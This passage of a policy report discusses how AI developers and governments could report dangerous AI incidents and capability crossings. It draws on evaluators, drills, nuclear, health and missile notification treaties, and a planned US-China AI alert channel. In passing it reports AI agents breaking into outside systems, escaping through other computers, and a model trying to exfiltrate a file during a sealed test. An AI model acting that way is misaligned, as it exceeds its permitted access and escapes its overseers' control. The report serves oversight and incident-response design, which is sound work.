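Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, and it can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions. These rights are useful because regulators can learn from a public refusal what to investigate.

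The four assessments also leave a gap in what they cover. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the choice of evaluators but points out that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Broken commitments are the events outsiders are least likely to notice, so an evaluator would add most by checking for them.

Money and access complicate the independence of nearly everyone involved. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially, yet it pays Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with the firm since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should do this work. METR accepts no payment for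 risk assessments, but it accepts access to models and free use of them, and it couldn't do the assessments without that access.

A well-placed evaluator can still miss things. The researchers who reviewed the Hugging Face incident had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people. The 40% figure may therefore be too high. If the developer decides what both its staff and its evaluators can see, the evaluators' chance of discovering a problem also won't be independent of the other chances of discovery.

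OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). That delay is reasonable for a public report, but publication rules need an exception for notifying the authorities. If an evaluator finds a crossing that the developer hasn't reported, the evaluator should tell the national authority at once. A developer could respond to such a rule by not inviting evaluators, so the rule would probably have to come with compulsory audits. Members of Congress have proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models.

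### Victims and outside researchers

Reuters reports that AI companies have often disclosed break-ins weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. Outsiders can also test a model themselves unless its developer keeps it to itself. In October 2026, the AI company Cohere said that Alibaba's model Qwen3.8 had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sealed test.

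Researchers need legal protection too, because looking for a flaw can resemble an attack. In the 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy*, OpenAI promises not to sue people for accidental violations while looking for security flaws in good faith. In return, they must report promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the flaw secret until OpenAI allows publication, which it aims to do within 90 days. This is one company's promise and covers ordinary security flaws. A legal safe harbour for reporting dangerous capabilities would be more useful if it also let the researcher tell the national authority on the first day.

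Victims mostly need help working out who attacked them. Developers could give authorities a list of the internet addresses their test machines use. Hugging Face might then have traced the attack to OpenAI within hours, although the list would not identify an agent that got out through somebody else's computer.

### Drills

Some reports don't arrive even though nobody wants to hide anything, as with OpenAI's overlooked alerts and its misdirected email about Medicare. Higher fines or a better safe harbour would not have fixed these faults.

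The Athens participants thought many response plans existed only on paper. Staff may never have practised them or may have forgotten their training, and fast progress in AI can make a plan obsolete. In aviation and nuclear safety, by contrast, exercises are mandatory and routine. They recommended regular joint exercises and said that, before releasing a high-risk system, developers should show that they can respond to an incident.

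A good drill would start at an inconvenient time, such as a Saturday night. An authority could arrange for a developer's logs to show a false but realistic sign that a model had copied itself, then measure how long the developer took to reach an official by phone. The developer's senior staff would need to know in advance, so that nobody shut down a real service or alarmed a foreign government.

Drills can also measure what share of the signs of a crossing a developer misses, which ordinary reports cannot. If an authority plants 20 signs over a year and the developer reports 14, the developer has caught 70% of them. With only 20 signs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 50% and 85%, but this is better than having no estimate. The planted signs would have to resemble real ones, and a company could still recognise a real crossing and hide it.

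### Voluntary or mandatory

The main argument for voluntary reporting is that it produces better reports. People who choose to share a problem are likely to explain it properly, while the Athens participants expected a purely mandatory system to produce poor reports that companies file only to comply. OpenAI's alleged answers to California's subpoenas would be an example, though the company was already under investigation. Voluntary schemes can also cover near misses and vague worries that would be hard to define in law. Fear of competition law may discourage companies from sharing even these, so the participants proposed a safe harbour for exchanges about safety.

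They also expected purely voluntary systems to miss serious harm, because companies have legal and reputational reasons to keep it quiet. Competition makes this worse. Suppose a report costs a company $50 million, including $30 million from customers who move to a rival that has stayed silent about similar problems. If every developer has to report, those customers have less reason to move, and the cost, C, might fall to $20 million. At q = 0.3, the loss needed to make reporting pay would then fall from $167 million to $67 million. A mandatory rule can therefore help companies that would prefer to be honest.

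European banking rules on computer failures show that a mandatory reporting trigger can be reasonably clear, because they use measurable limits such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or a cost above €100,000. A bank can check these much more quickly than it can decide whether a failure is "serious". But they measure damage after it has started, so they are a better model for AI incidents than for early-warning thresholds.

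Events in 2026 partly support both sides. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its three break-ins, although no law clearly required it to, while Google confirmed its case only after a newspaper reported it. On 16 September OpenAI adopted a framework that favours disclosure "even when significance is uncertain", and two months later California sued the company. Whether companies keep disclosing as much voluntarily will depend partly on how the court treats the reports OpenAI chose to publish.

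The Athens participants suggested mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses and early warnings. This division makes sense for most near misses, but it would make reporting voluntary when a model crosses an early-warning threshold, and detection asymmetry is greatest for those crossings. A short, confidential and compulsory notice to the national authority would suit them better. Companies could still share the technical lessons voluntarily, and the authority could use drills and evaluators to check whether companies were sending the notices.

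## What nuclear, health and military agreements show

A notice to a national authority stays inside one country unless the government passes it on. For more than fifty years, governments have promised to warn each other of nuclear accidents, disease outbreaks and missile launches. Some of these promises have survived very bad relations, but in other crises one government did not answer another's calls. The table compares five agreements.

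| | Nuclear accidents convention (1986) | International Health Regulations (2005) | US-Soviet accidents agreement (1971) | US-Soviet launch agreement (1988) | US-China maritime agreement (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | A radioactive release that may cross a border and matter for safety there | One case of four diseases, or two "yes" answers to four questions | A possible nuclear detonation, unidentified objects on warning systems, some missile launches | Any launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile | None |
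| **Clock** | "Forthwith" | 24 hours after assessment | "Immediately", or in advance for launches | At least 24 hours before launch | None |
| **Content** | Time, place and nature, then cause, release and weather | Cases, deaths, laboratory results, control measures | Not specified | Date, launch area, impact area | Topics for meetings |
| **Recipient** | States that may be affected, and the nuclear agency | World Health Organization | The other party | The other party | The other party |
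| **Confidentiality** | Open unless the sender asks for secrecy | Limited circulation at first | Not specified | Confidential by default | Only an agreed summary may go to others |
| **Record** | No notice of a 2017 release | Often slow, and sometimes costly for the country that reports | Hotline used dozens of times | Russia still committed to launch notices in 2026 | Little help in the 2001 crisis |

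### Nuclear accidents

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government warned no other country. On 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away, where staff at first suspected a leak at their own plant. The Soviet government announced the accident that evening, almost 68 hours after the explosion, after Swedish diplomats had begun asking questions.

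Governments adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It needed the consent of only three states, so it entered into force a month later, on 27 October 1986, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's circular *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986).

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires a state to give notice of an accident when two conditions are met. Radioactive material must have been released or be likely to be, and the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. It also covers accidents at private companies, so a government may need a company to report an accident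 before it can notify anyone else.

The first message has to give only the nature of the accident, the time and, where appropriate, the exact location. Fuller information must follow "promptly", including the cause, the weather that will carry the release and any steps to protect people nearby. The sender has to report only what it knows at the time, so not knowing the cause is no reason to delay the first message. Each government must also keep a contact point open at all hours.

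But "forthwith" sets no deadline in hours, so a government could spend a day working out whether the wind would carry the release abroad and still claim to have acted forthwith.

The Convention's list of covered facilities leaves out nuclear weapons. States "may notify" others of accidents outside the list, but they don't have to. All five recognised nuclear powers declared that they would report weapons accidents voluntarily. This was probably as much as they would accept, because the location and condition of a damaged weapon are among the things a military most wants to hide.

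In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance found in spent nuclear fuel, but no government sent a notice of a release. In 2019, a scientific team led by Olivier Masson concluded that the release had probably come from the southern Urals, where Russia's Mayak complex reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia has denied that an accident there caused it.

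The radioactivity measured in most of Europe was far too low to harm anyone. Even if Russia had admitted a release, it could have argued that it had no duty to report because no other state's safety was at stake. European states could tell from the measurements that something had happened, but the Convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect a site on that basis. If talks didn't settle a dispute within a year, another state could take it to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, though countries can opt out of this when they join the Convention.

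### Disease

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, set out when governments must notify the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency. They took effect in their present form in 2007 (WHO, *International Health Regulations (IHR 2005)*, 2005).

Annex 2 contains the test. Its chart, the *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, starts with four diseases that a country must always report: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype and SARS. A single case is enough. For other events, including those with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions:

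1. Is the effect on public health serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk that it will spread internationally?
4. Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If two answers are "yes", the country must notify WHO. Suppose a hospital has six patients with an unexplained pneumonia, and two of them are nurses who caught it at work. The outbreak is serious and unusual, so the country has to report it before anyone knows the cause or whether it will spread abroad. The fixed list makes the most familiar dangers quick to report, while the questions cover diseases that were unknown when the drafters wrote the list. The last question is strange because it makes the likelihood of punishment a reason to report.

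A country must notify WHO within 24 hours of assessing an event, as WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)* explains, but the article on notification sets no time limit for the assessment itself. Annex 1 expects governments to be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but this is a standard for a country's capacity, so it does not create an overall limit of 72 hours. Russia, Malaysia, India, the United States and New Zealand proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to the article, according to a compilation of amendments by WHO (2023). The text that countries adopted in 2024 leaves it out.

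National procedures can add further delay. The UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol* requires the health ministry to approve a notice about a disease on the fixed list, and starts the 24-hour period at confirmation. If officials strongly suspect the disease but have no laboratory result, they "may" discuss it with WHO. An AI developer would have much the same freedom to wait if its reporting deadline ran from confirmation.

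Under the current rules, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), WHO can use reports from sources other than the country concerned, such as doctors or the press, and keep a source confidential where it has good reason. It then asks the government to verify the report, and the government must reply and share whatever information it has within 24 hours. Other countries must also tell WHO, within 24 hours as far as practicable, if they find infected travellers or contaminated goods that point to a danger elsewhere.

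If a government refuses help and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" share what it knows with other countries. Until the 2024 amendments, the word was "may". Otherwise, WHO must limit how widely it circulates a country's own notice until, for example, it has declared an international emergency or confirmed that the disease is spreading across borders. It can still confidentially send other governments the information they need to protect themselves.

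WHO used its power to request information from governments at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On 31 December 2019, its office in China found a public statement from Wuhan's health authority about cases of pneumonia. WHO asked the Chinese government about them on 1 January and received information on 3 January, about a day late. Having an outside source helped WHO get a first answer within three days, but did not ensure that the answer was complete.

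Most of the delay in reporting disease probably comes before anyone has to decide whether to notify. *Global capacity for emerging infectious disease detection* (Chan et al., 2010) examined outbreaks that WHO had confirmed between 1996 and 2009. Over that period, the median time from the start of an outbreak to its discovery fell from about 30 days to 14, and the median time to the first public report fell from 40 days to 19, so discovery accounted for most of the wait in 2009. The improvement began long before the new regulations took effect, so they can't explain all of it. The study also measured public reports, which may come later than private notices to WHO.

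Seven major reviews of the 2014 Ebola epidemic found that poor compliance with the International Health Regulations contributed to the slow response, according to Wikipedia's article on the regulations. The article adds that governments may hesitate to report if they expect unjustified restrictions on travel and trade.

South Africa faced travel bans after it reported the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021. Britain stopped flights from six southern African countries two days later, and the United States and the European Union soon imposed restrictions too. South Africa's foreign ministry complained that the bans punished the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch officials later found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so the variant had reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

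WHO can advise governments against such bans, but its recommendations are not binding. This case shows that a country can report quickly and still be penalized for it, though it is not evidence of how many governments have since kept quiet. Governments that impose the bans may have a defensible reason, because even an imperfect restriction can give them a few days to prepare.

### Missiles and accidents between rivals

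In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971) also requires each side to tell the other if unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, or interference with those systems, could create a risk of war.

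A country that launches a missile by accident gains as much from warning its rival as the rival does, because it badly wants the rival to know that the launch was an accident. By contrast, when a country warns its neighbours of a reactor leak, they benefit and it mostly gets the blame.

Urgent messages under the 1971 agreement go over the hotline that the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis. They used it dozens of times during the Cold War, according to *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026).

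The hotline is for heads of government, which makes it impractical for routine notices such as those of test launches. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow to handle routine messages. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) required both centres to use the same make and model of fax machine and their representatives to meet at least once a year. Each side sent messages in its own language. The centres have no role in managing a crisis, but either side can send extra messages as a sign of goodwill. They began with two types of notice, both about missile launches, and later carried messages under several other treaties.

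The 1971 agreement required notice of missile launches only if they went beyond a country's own territory in the direction of the other. The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Notifications of ICBM and SLBM Launches* (1988) extended this requirement to every launch of a long-range or submarine-launched ballistic missile.

When a submarine is going to fire a missile, the agreement requires the sender to name only the sea or the quarter of an ocean from which it will fire. This prevents the recipient from mistaking a test for an attack without revealing the submarine's exact location. The sender also chooses how large an impact area to announce. A notice stays valid for four days, so a short postponement needs no second message.

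The modest 1988 agreement on missile launch notices has outlasted much more ambitious ones. In February 2023 President Putin suspended New START, the treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia said the next month that it would keep sending notices under the 1988 agreement, according to CGTN (2023). ClickOrlando's *Russia to keep missile test notices under Cold War-era deal* (2023) reported that it was unclear whether these would cover every test New START had covered. New START expired in February 2026, and Russian officials have since repeated their commitment to launch notices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

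The agreement probably survived because it requires little of each side and protects both from a fatal mistake. It also has its own legal text, so it didn't end with the larger treaty. Satellites can detect a launch within minutes, which lets each country quickly tell whether the other is complying.

China has no such agreement with the United States. On 6 July 2026 it fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific. A State Department official told Reuters that China had given Washington only a few hours' notice and too little detail (Martina, in *US criticizes China for short notice ahead of missile test*). China had also notified the United States of a test in 2024, according to CSIS's *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (2026). Neither notice followed the procedures of the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary arrangement on missiles.

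The Arms Control Association's *China Tests Submarine-Launched Missile in Pacific* reported that the United States and 40 other countries called in August for at least 24 hours' notice of such tests. By May, the five nuclear powers had not agreed to an American proposal to notify one another of launches.

China has a launch notification agreement with Russia, which Russia's parliament extended to 2030, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Ballistic missile launch notification agreement entered into force*. China therefore does not object to launch notices in principle. Its objections seem to concern the United States, and the history of US-China hotlines gives some idea of why.

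### Calls between Washington and Beijing

 

The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of January 1998 requires no notification, though it is sometimes grouped with these notification agreements. Its text ("The World and Japan" Database, *Agreement on Establishing a Consultation Mechanism to Strengthen Military Maritime Safety*, 1998) provides for annual meetings of two or three days, working groups, and special meetings if both sides agree. A hotline between the two presidents followed in April 1998.

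The hotline's first serious test came in May 1999, after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) reported that President Clinton wanted to tell President Jiang Zemin the bombing was a mistake, but couldn't reach him. The two men spoke on the night of 14 May, a week after the bombing, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000).

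On 1 April 2001, an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew landed at a Chinese base, where the military detained them. The US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, recalls in The Wire China's *Eleven Days Part I* that the Chinese foreign ministry wasn't accepting the embassy's calls.

Chinese officials received Prueher, the US ambassador, almost 12 hours after the 2001 mid-air collision. In ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), Darryl Johnson, then a State Department official, gives some ordinary reasons for the delay. It was a Sunday morning, the foreign ministry apparently had no round-the-clock operations centre, and most senior leaders were out of town planting trees. When President Jiang later left for Latin America, the talks practically stopped because nobody else could make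 decisions. The foreign ministry also promised access to the US crew, which the military then delayed.

Accounts of the silence differ. The Pacific Forum (2022) says it lasted 24 hours and that nobody used the presidential hotline. In The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum*, a former official said President Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang. Both accounts could be true if Bush's staff used other lines.

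The two countries agreed on a separate defence telephone link in 2008, after both crises. It has worked for routine calls, but these require 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. The Chinese ministry said Washington had "not created the proper atmosphere".

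Freeman and McFarland argue that China sees crisis hotlines as making it safer for the American military to operate near China, which Beijing wants it to stop doing. Silence can also provide leverage. And lower-ranking officials may not dare to speak to a foreign government until the leadership has decided how to respond, which can take days.

The link did work in the autumn of 2020, when China wanted the information. It feared an American attack before the presidential election, and the top US general, Mark Milley, called to reassure his Chinese counterpart. China's choices also vary with the partner. The Jamestown Foundation's *Understanding the PRC's Selective Use of Military Hotlines* reports that China has repeatedly avoided its line with the Philippines but agreed to set one up with Vietnam's navy. A duty officer could fix the problems of a Sunday morning in 2001, but could not make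 a government answer a call it has decided to ignore.

### What carries over to AI

Radiation, disease and missiles all leave evidence that other countries can detect for themselves. AI often doesn't.

| Event | What outsiders can detect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident | Radiation downwind | Sweden detected Chernobyl's fallout after about two days |
| New disease variant | Infected people abroad | Dutch samples contained Omicron before South Africa's report |
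| Missile launch | The rocket's heat, from satellites | Detection within minutes |
| Break-in by an AI agent | Traces in the victim's logs | Hugging Face noticed, but Services Australia did not |
| Dangerous capability in a sealed test | Usually nothing, unless an insider talks | The water-plant case |

A company has more reason to report a crossing if outsiders are likely to discover it anyway. In the earlier calculation, reporting cost a company $50 million. If the chance of discovery is 95%, reporting makes financial sense once being caught would cost more than about $53 million. If the chance is 5%, being caught would have to cost more than $1 billion. Governments covered by the nuclear and health agreements mostly face a high chance of discovery, and getting them to report is still difficult. An AI agreement would often cover crossings that outsiders are unlikely to discover, so copying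 the wording of the nuclear and health agreements would not reproduce even their mixed results.

It is also hard to tell which countries are affected when an AI model crosses a red line or threshold. Wind and geography determine which countries need to know about a radioactive release, but a model that can hack water plants could threaten any country that uses the same software, and one that can help design a virus could threaten every country. The 1986 nuclear accident convention's rule of notifying states that may be "physically affected" therefore gives little guidance for AI.

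The content of an AI warning can also be more dangerous than that of a nuclear accident warning, since a description of a radioactive cloud doesn't help anyone build a reactor. The 1988 agreement is the better precedent here because its notices include what the recipient needs to interpret an event and leave the rest vague, much like the notice to foreign governments in the water-plant case.

Advance notice applies only partly to AI. A developer knows when it will start a large training run or release a model, just as a government knows when it will launch a missile. But a new capability may surprise the developer, so nobody can promise 24 hours' notice of it. A notice about training would also be harder for other governments to check than a launch notice, which they can compare with satellite data.

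The Annex 2 test transfers quite well to AI. Governments would always have to report a short list of crossings, and would use a few questions to decide whether to report others. This would suit AI, as it suits disease, because some dangers are familiar and others will be new. No international body has a right like WHO's to ask about rumours of AI crossings. Such a right would be useful because the first sign of a hidden crossing may come from an employee or an evaluator.

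Round-the-clock contact points are inexpensive and would help with any kind of event. An agreement not to punish countries for reporting would too, although the travel bans that followed South Africa's report of Omicron suggest that governments would break it if they were frightened enough.

None of this helps if the notifying government doesn't know about the crossing. The Soviet state ran Chernobyl, and armed forces know about their own missile launches, but private companies run the leading American AI laboratories. Under the laws in force in late November 2026, one of these companies could find a dangerous capability in a sealed test without having to tell the US government promptly. If it didn't, the government would have nothing to pass on to other states.

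## A notification channel between the United States and China

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. By late November neither government had published what would go through it, who would answer or how quickly. Those details matter because the two governments' earlier hotlines failed in several crises.

### What the two governments have agreed

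The channel grew out of President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, after which China's foreign ministry announced an official dialogue on AI. According to Karson and Koh, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks on a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. The talks took about four months to arrange. Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that they would be the first official talks solely about AI since Trump returned to office.

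The two sides met during a round of trade negotiations. China's Commerce Ministry placed the dialogue under the two countries' "economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng chaired the dialogue and that their teams agreed there on a channel for major AI emergencies.

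The formal announcements followed President Xi's visit to Washington. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) on 25 September, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) a day later. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two wordings side by side, and they nearly match on the channel. Both governments agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents, but neither text defines an incident, names an office or sets a response time.

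The American text uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text uses "AI". This could cause trouble if anyone reads the American term literally, because an ordinary hacking agent is not a superintelligence. The Chinese text adds that the two militaries will conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication, so an accident with an AI-controlled weapon might fall under either arrangement or both.

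Bessent added on 10 November that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

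Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for closer coordination to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. China said the leaders also agreed to draw up an "action plan" for the overall relationship. The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The next day, Bessent announced an understanding on military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that it is in no written statement. The meeting gave the channel some political support but added no public detail about it.

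It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November took place. UDN reported that the two sides had confirmed the date as 27 November, but it cited no official statement. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that on 25 November Washington announced plans for new tariffs on its main trading partners, including 20% on China, and that China's Commerce Ministry replied that it reserved the right to protect its interests. The AI talks belong to the same trade mechanism, so a tariff dispute could easily delay them.

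| Question | Public position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does the channel exist? | Both governments have agreed to create it; neither has announced that it is working |
| What triggers an alert? | "Incidents", which neither government has defined |
| Does it cover capability crossings? | Neither official text mentions them |
| Who answers? | No offices named |
| How fast? | No response time given |
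| When do the two sides meet next? | 27 November, according to one newspaper |

### Two designs

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has published two designs that could fill these gaps. Karson and Koh propose a narrow, voluntary channel for urgent technical messages. The channel would create no enforceable commitments and would cover dangers that threaten both countries, such as malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and misuse by non-state actors. A government that believed the other had attacked it would have to complain elsewhere.

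Karson and Koh give the channel three tiers of use, drawing on the Frontier Model Forum's distinction between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. They prefer the word "notification" to "reporting", which sounds like a legal duty. Three tiers built on that distinction might work like this:

| Tier | Illustration | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Routine exchange | Each side sends new test methods and an updated contact list | Monthly |
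| Alert | Criminals have stolen a dangerous model and are spreading copies | Within an hour of the government learning of it |
| Response | Technical staff on both sides trace the copies | Continuous until the danger is over |

Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body with four functions:

- developing shared definitions and categories of AI risks and incidents;
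- exchanging routine information about risks, incidents and each country's own rules;
- setting up procedures for notifying each other of incidents;
- consulting after an incident and reviewing what happened.

Representatives appointed by the two governments would lead a coordinating group, with subgroups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity specialists from both military and civilian fields. The governments would introduce the arrangement in phases. Existing defence channels would handle military AI in the physical world, such as drones.

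Godek and Elmgren take the 1998 maritime agreement as their model because it shows that Washington and Beijing can keep a dialogue going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. That is a good reason to copy it for definitions and reviews, but it is a poor model for emergencies because it was little help after the Hainan collision.

The designs fit together fairly well. The two governments could agree on definitions and procedures in a standing dialogue, then send alerts through a separate channel. Their September agreement includes both, but so far they have created only the dialogue.

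### Who should answer

Karson and Koh suggest that the State Department run the American side with support from CAISI, the government's model-testing centre. The State Department already hosts the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, and CAISI knows the developers. In China, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates AI and assesses models before their release. CAC could also take the lead, so that alerts would go directly to people who understand them.

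For now, the politicians in charge are trade negotiators. Bessent and He meet often and have their leaders' attention, which helps get an agreement signed. But their staffs can't assess a suspicious log, and every tariff deadline, such as the expiry of the current trade truce on 10 January 2027, gives one of them a reason to cancel a meeting. It would be sensible to leave the dialogue with them and give the alert desk to agencies that would use it only for alerts.

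The channel also needs people with similar expertise at both ends. The United States sent technical experts to the official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024, while China sent mainly political and foreign-policy officials, which Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls a mismatch. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* attributes it to different aims. China seemed to treat the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had treated climate talks, while Washington wanted a specialised channel for managing risks. In an emergency, the same mismatch would leave American engineers explaining technical evidence, such as log files, to Chinese diplomats.

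Even well-chosen host agencies need authority to act. Asia Society's Center for China Analysis' *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise follow-up, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". The duty officers' powers matter just as much. If officers have standing permission to confirm receipt and pass technical details to the victims, leaders can take more time over everything else.

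### What should set off an alert

Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. Under Karson and Koh's strict definition, an incident must endanger life or property "in a way that requires an urgent large-scale response", and slow problems such as a gradual decline in a model's performance do not count.

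This keeps trivial events out of the channel, but it also excludes some of the events most likely to cause a misunderstanding. Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the Medicare break-in would have qualified, because neither needed a large-scale response. The Straits Times also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if AI agents entered sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure in the same way. Neither government has an obvious way to assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way. A text from the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing also warns that the victim could mistake AI-enabled cyber incidents for intentional escalation.

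The trigger should therefore take account of how an event looks from the other side. A short list might be enough to begin with:

- an AI system from one country is operating without permission in the other's critical infrastructure;
- someone has stolen a dangerous model and nobody has confirmed that the copies are secure;
- a developer cannot stop a model that could cause serious harm outside its own systems;
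- an event involving AI could reasonably look to the other government like a deliberate attack.

The last item is perhaps the easiest to negotiate because the sender benefits from giving the warning, as with the 1971 US-Soviet agreement on accidents.

Whether the channel should cover capability crossings is a harder question. If a model passed a biological threshold in a sealed American laboratory, an alert would reveal something about the American lead and give Beijing little to do that day. But a channel that excluded all crossings would report problems only after they had begun. Tsinghua CISS argues that AI could give small groups biological capabilities once found only in advanced state laboratories, and that neither country would benefit. On that view, Chinese health officials could use advance notice.

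As a modest start, each government could send the other a copy of any public announcement of a crossing a few hours before it appears. OpenAI publicly announced its provisional finding about Astra on 7 August, so a message to Beijing that morning would have put the channel to use while disclosing only what was about to become public. Notices about crossings that a developer intends to keep secret could wait until the two sides have a common scale for describing them.

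Some of the work needed to create such a scale has begun unofficially. Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* describes a meeting where Chinese and American experts discussed a framework for sorting AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control". They also practised scenarios involving non-state actors and AI systems that behave inconsistently. With an agreed scale, one government could tell the other that a model had reached, say, the third tier for biology without handing over the test results.

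### Fault, forgery and receipt

An alert that begins "our agent is in your hospitals" reads like an admission of fault. The government sending it will worry about claims for compensation, and the developer will worry about lawsuits, since California's case against OpenAI draws partly on the company's own disclosures. Lawyers given a few hours to review the alert would cut most of the information the recipient needs.

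The two governments could agree beforehand that sending an alert is not an admission of legal responsibility and that neither will use one as evidence of fault. The protection should cover only the message, so a hospital seeking compensation could still use its own records to prove what happened.

Karson and Koh also want to keep attribution (deciding who was responsible) out of the channel. That makes sense for accusations, but in many alerts the most useful information will be that the agent is American and nobody sent it, which is also attribution. The rule should let a government identify its own country's systems but not use the channel to blame the other country's.

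A forged alert that convinced Beijing an American AI agent was loose in its power grid might lead Chinese operators to shut down part of the grid themselves. Each centre should sign its messages digitally, using a secret key to produce a code that the other centre can check. Any change to the message makes the check fail. Someone who stole the key could still sign a false alert, so before taking drastic action the recipient should call back on a number the two sides exchanged in person. Since software can now imitate a familiar voice, the officers might also ask each other for a word from a printed list.

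In addition to an automatic acknowledgment, a duty officer should reply to the alert within 15 minutes, repeating back the type of event and the systems affected. If nobody replies, the sender tries a second office and then the embassy. The reply should mean only that someone has read the alert, so that the officer can send it without deciding whether to believe the alert.

### Keeping the line in use

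The channel should carry something every week, if only a test message. If all 52 tests in a year succeed, officials can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 6%. Daily tests would bring that figure below 1%. (They would show that the equipment and staff were ready, and nothing about whether a government would choose to answer in a crisis.)

Drills could cover more of the process. Twice a year, each side might send an alert marked as an exercise at an unannounced hour and measure how long it takes to reach a technician at a fictional hospital. Routine exchanges would also let the officers learn one another's vocabulary and habits before a real alert.

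### Objections

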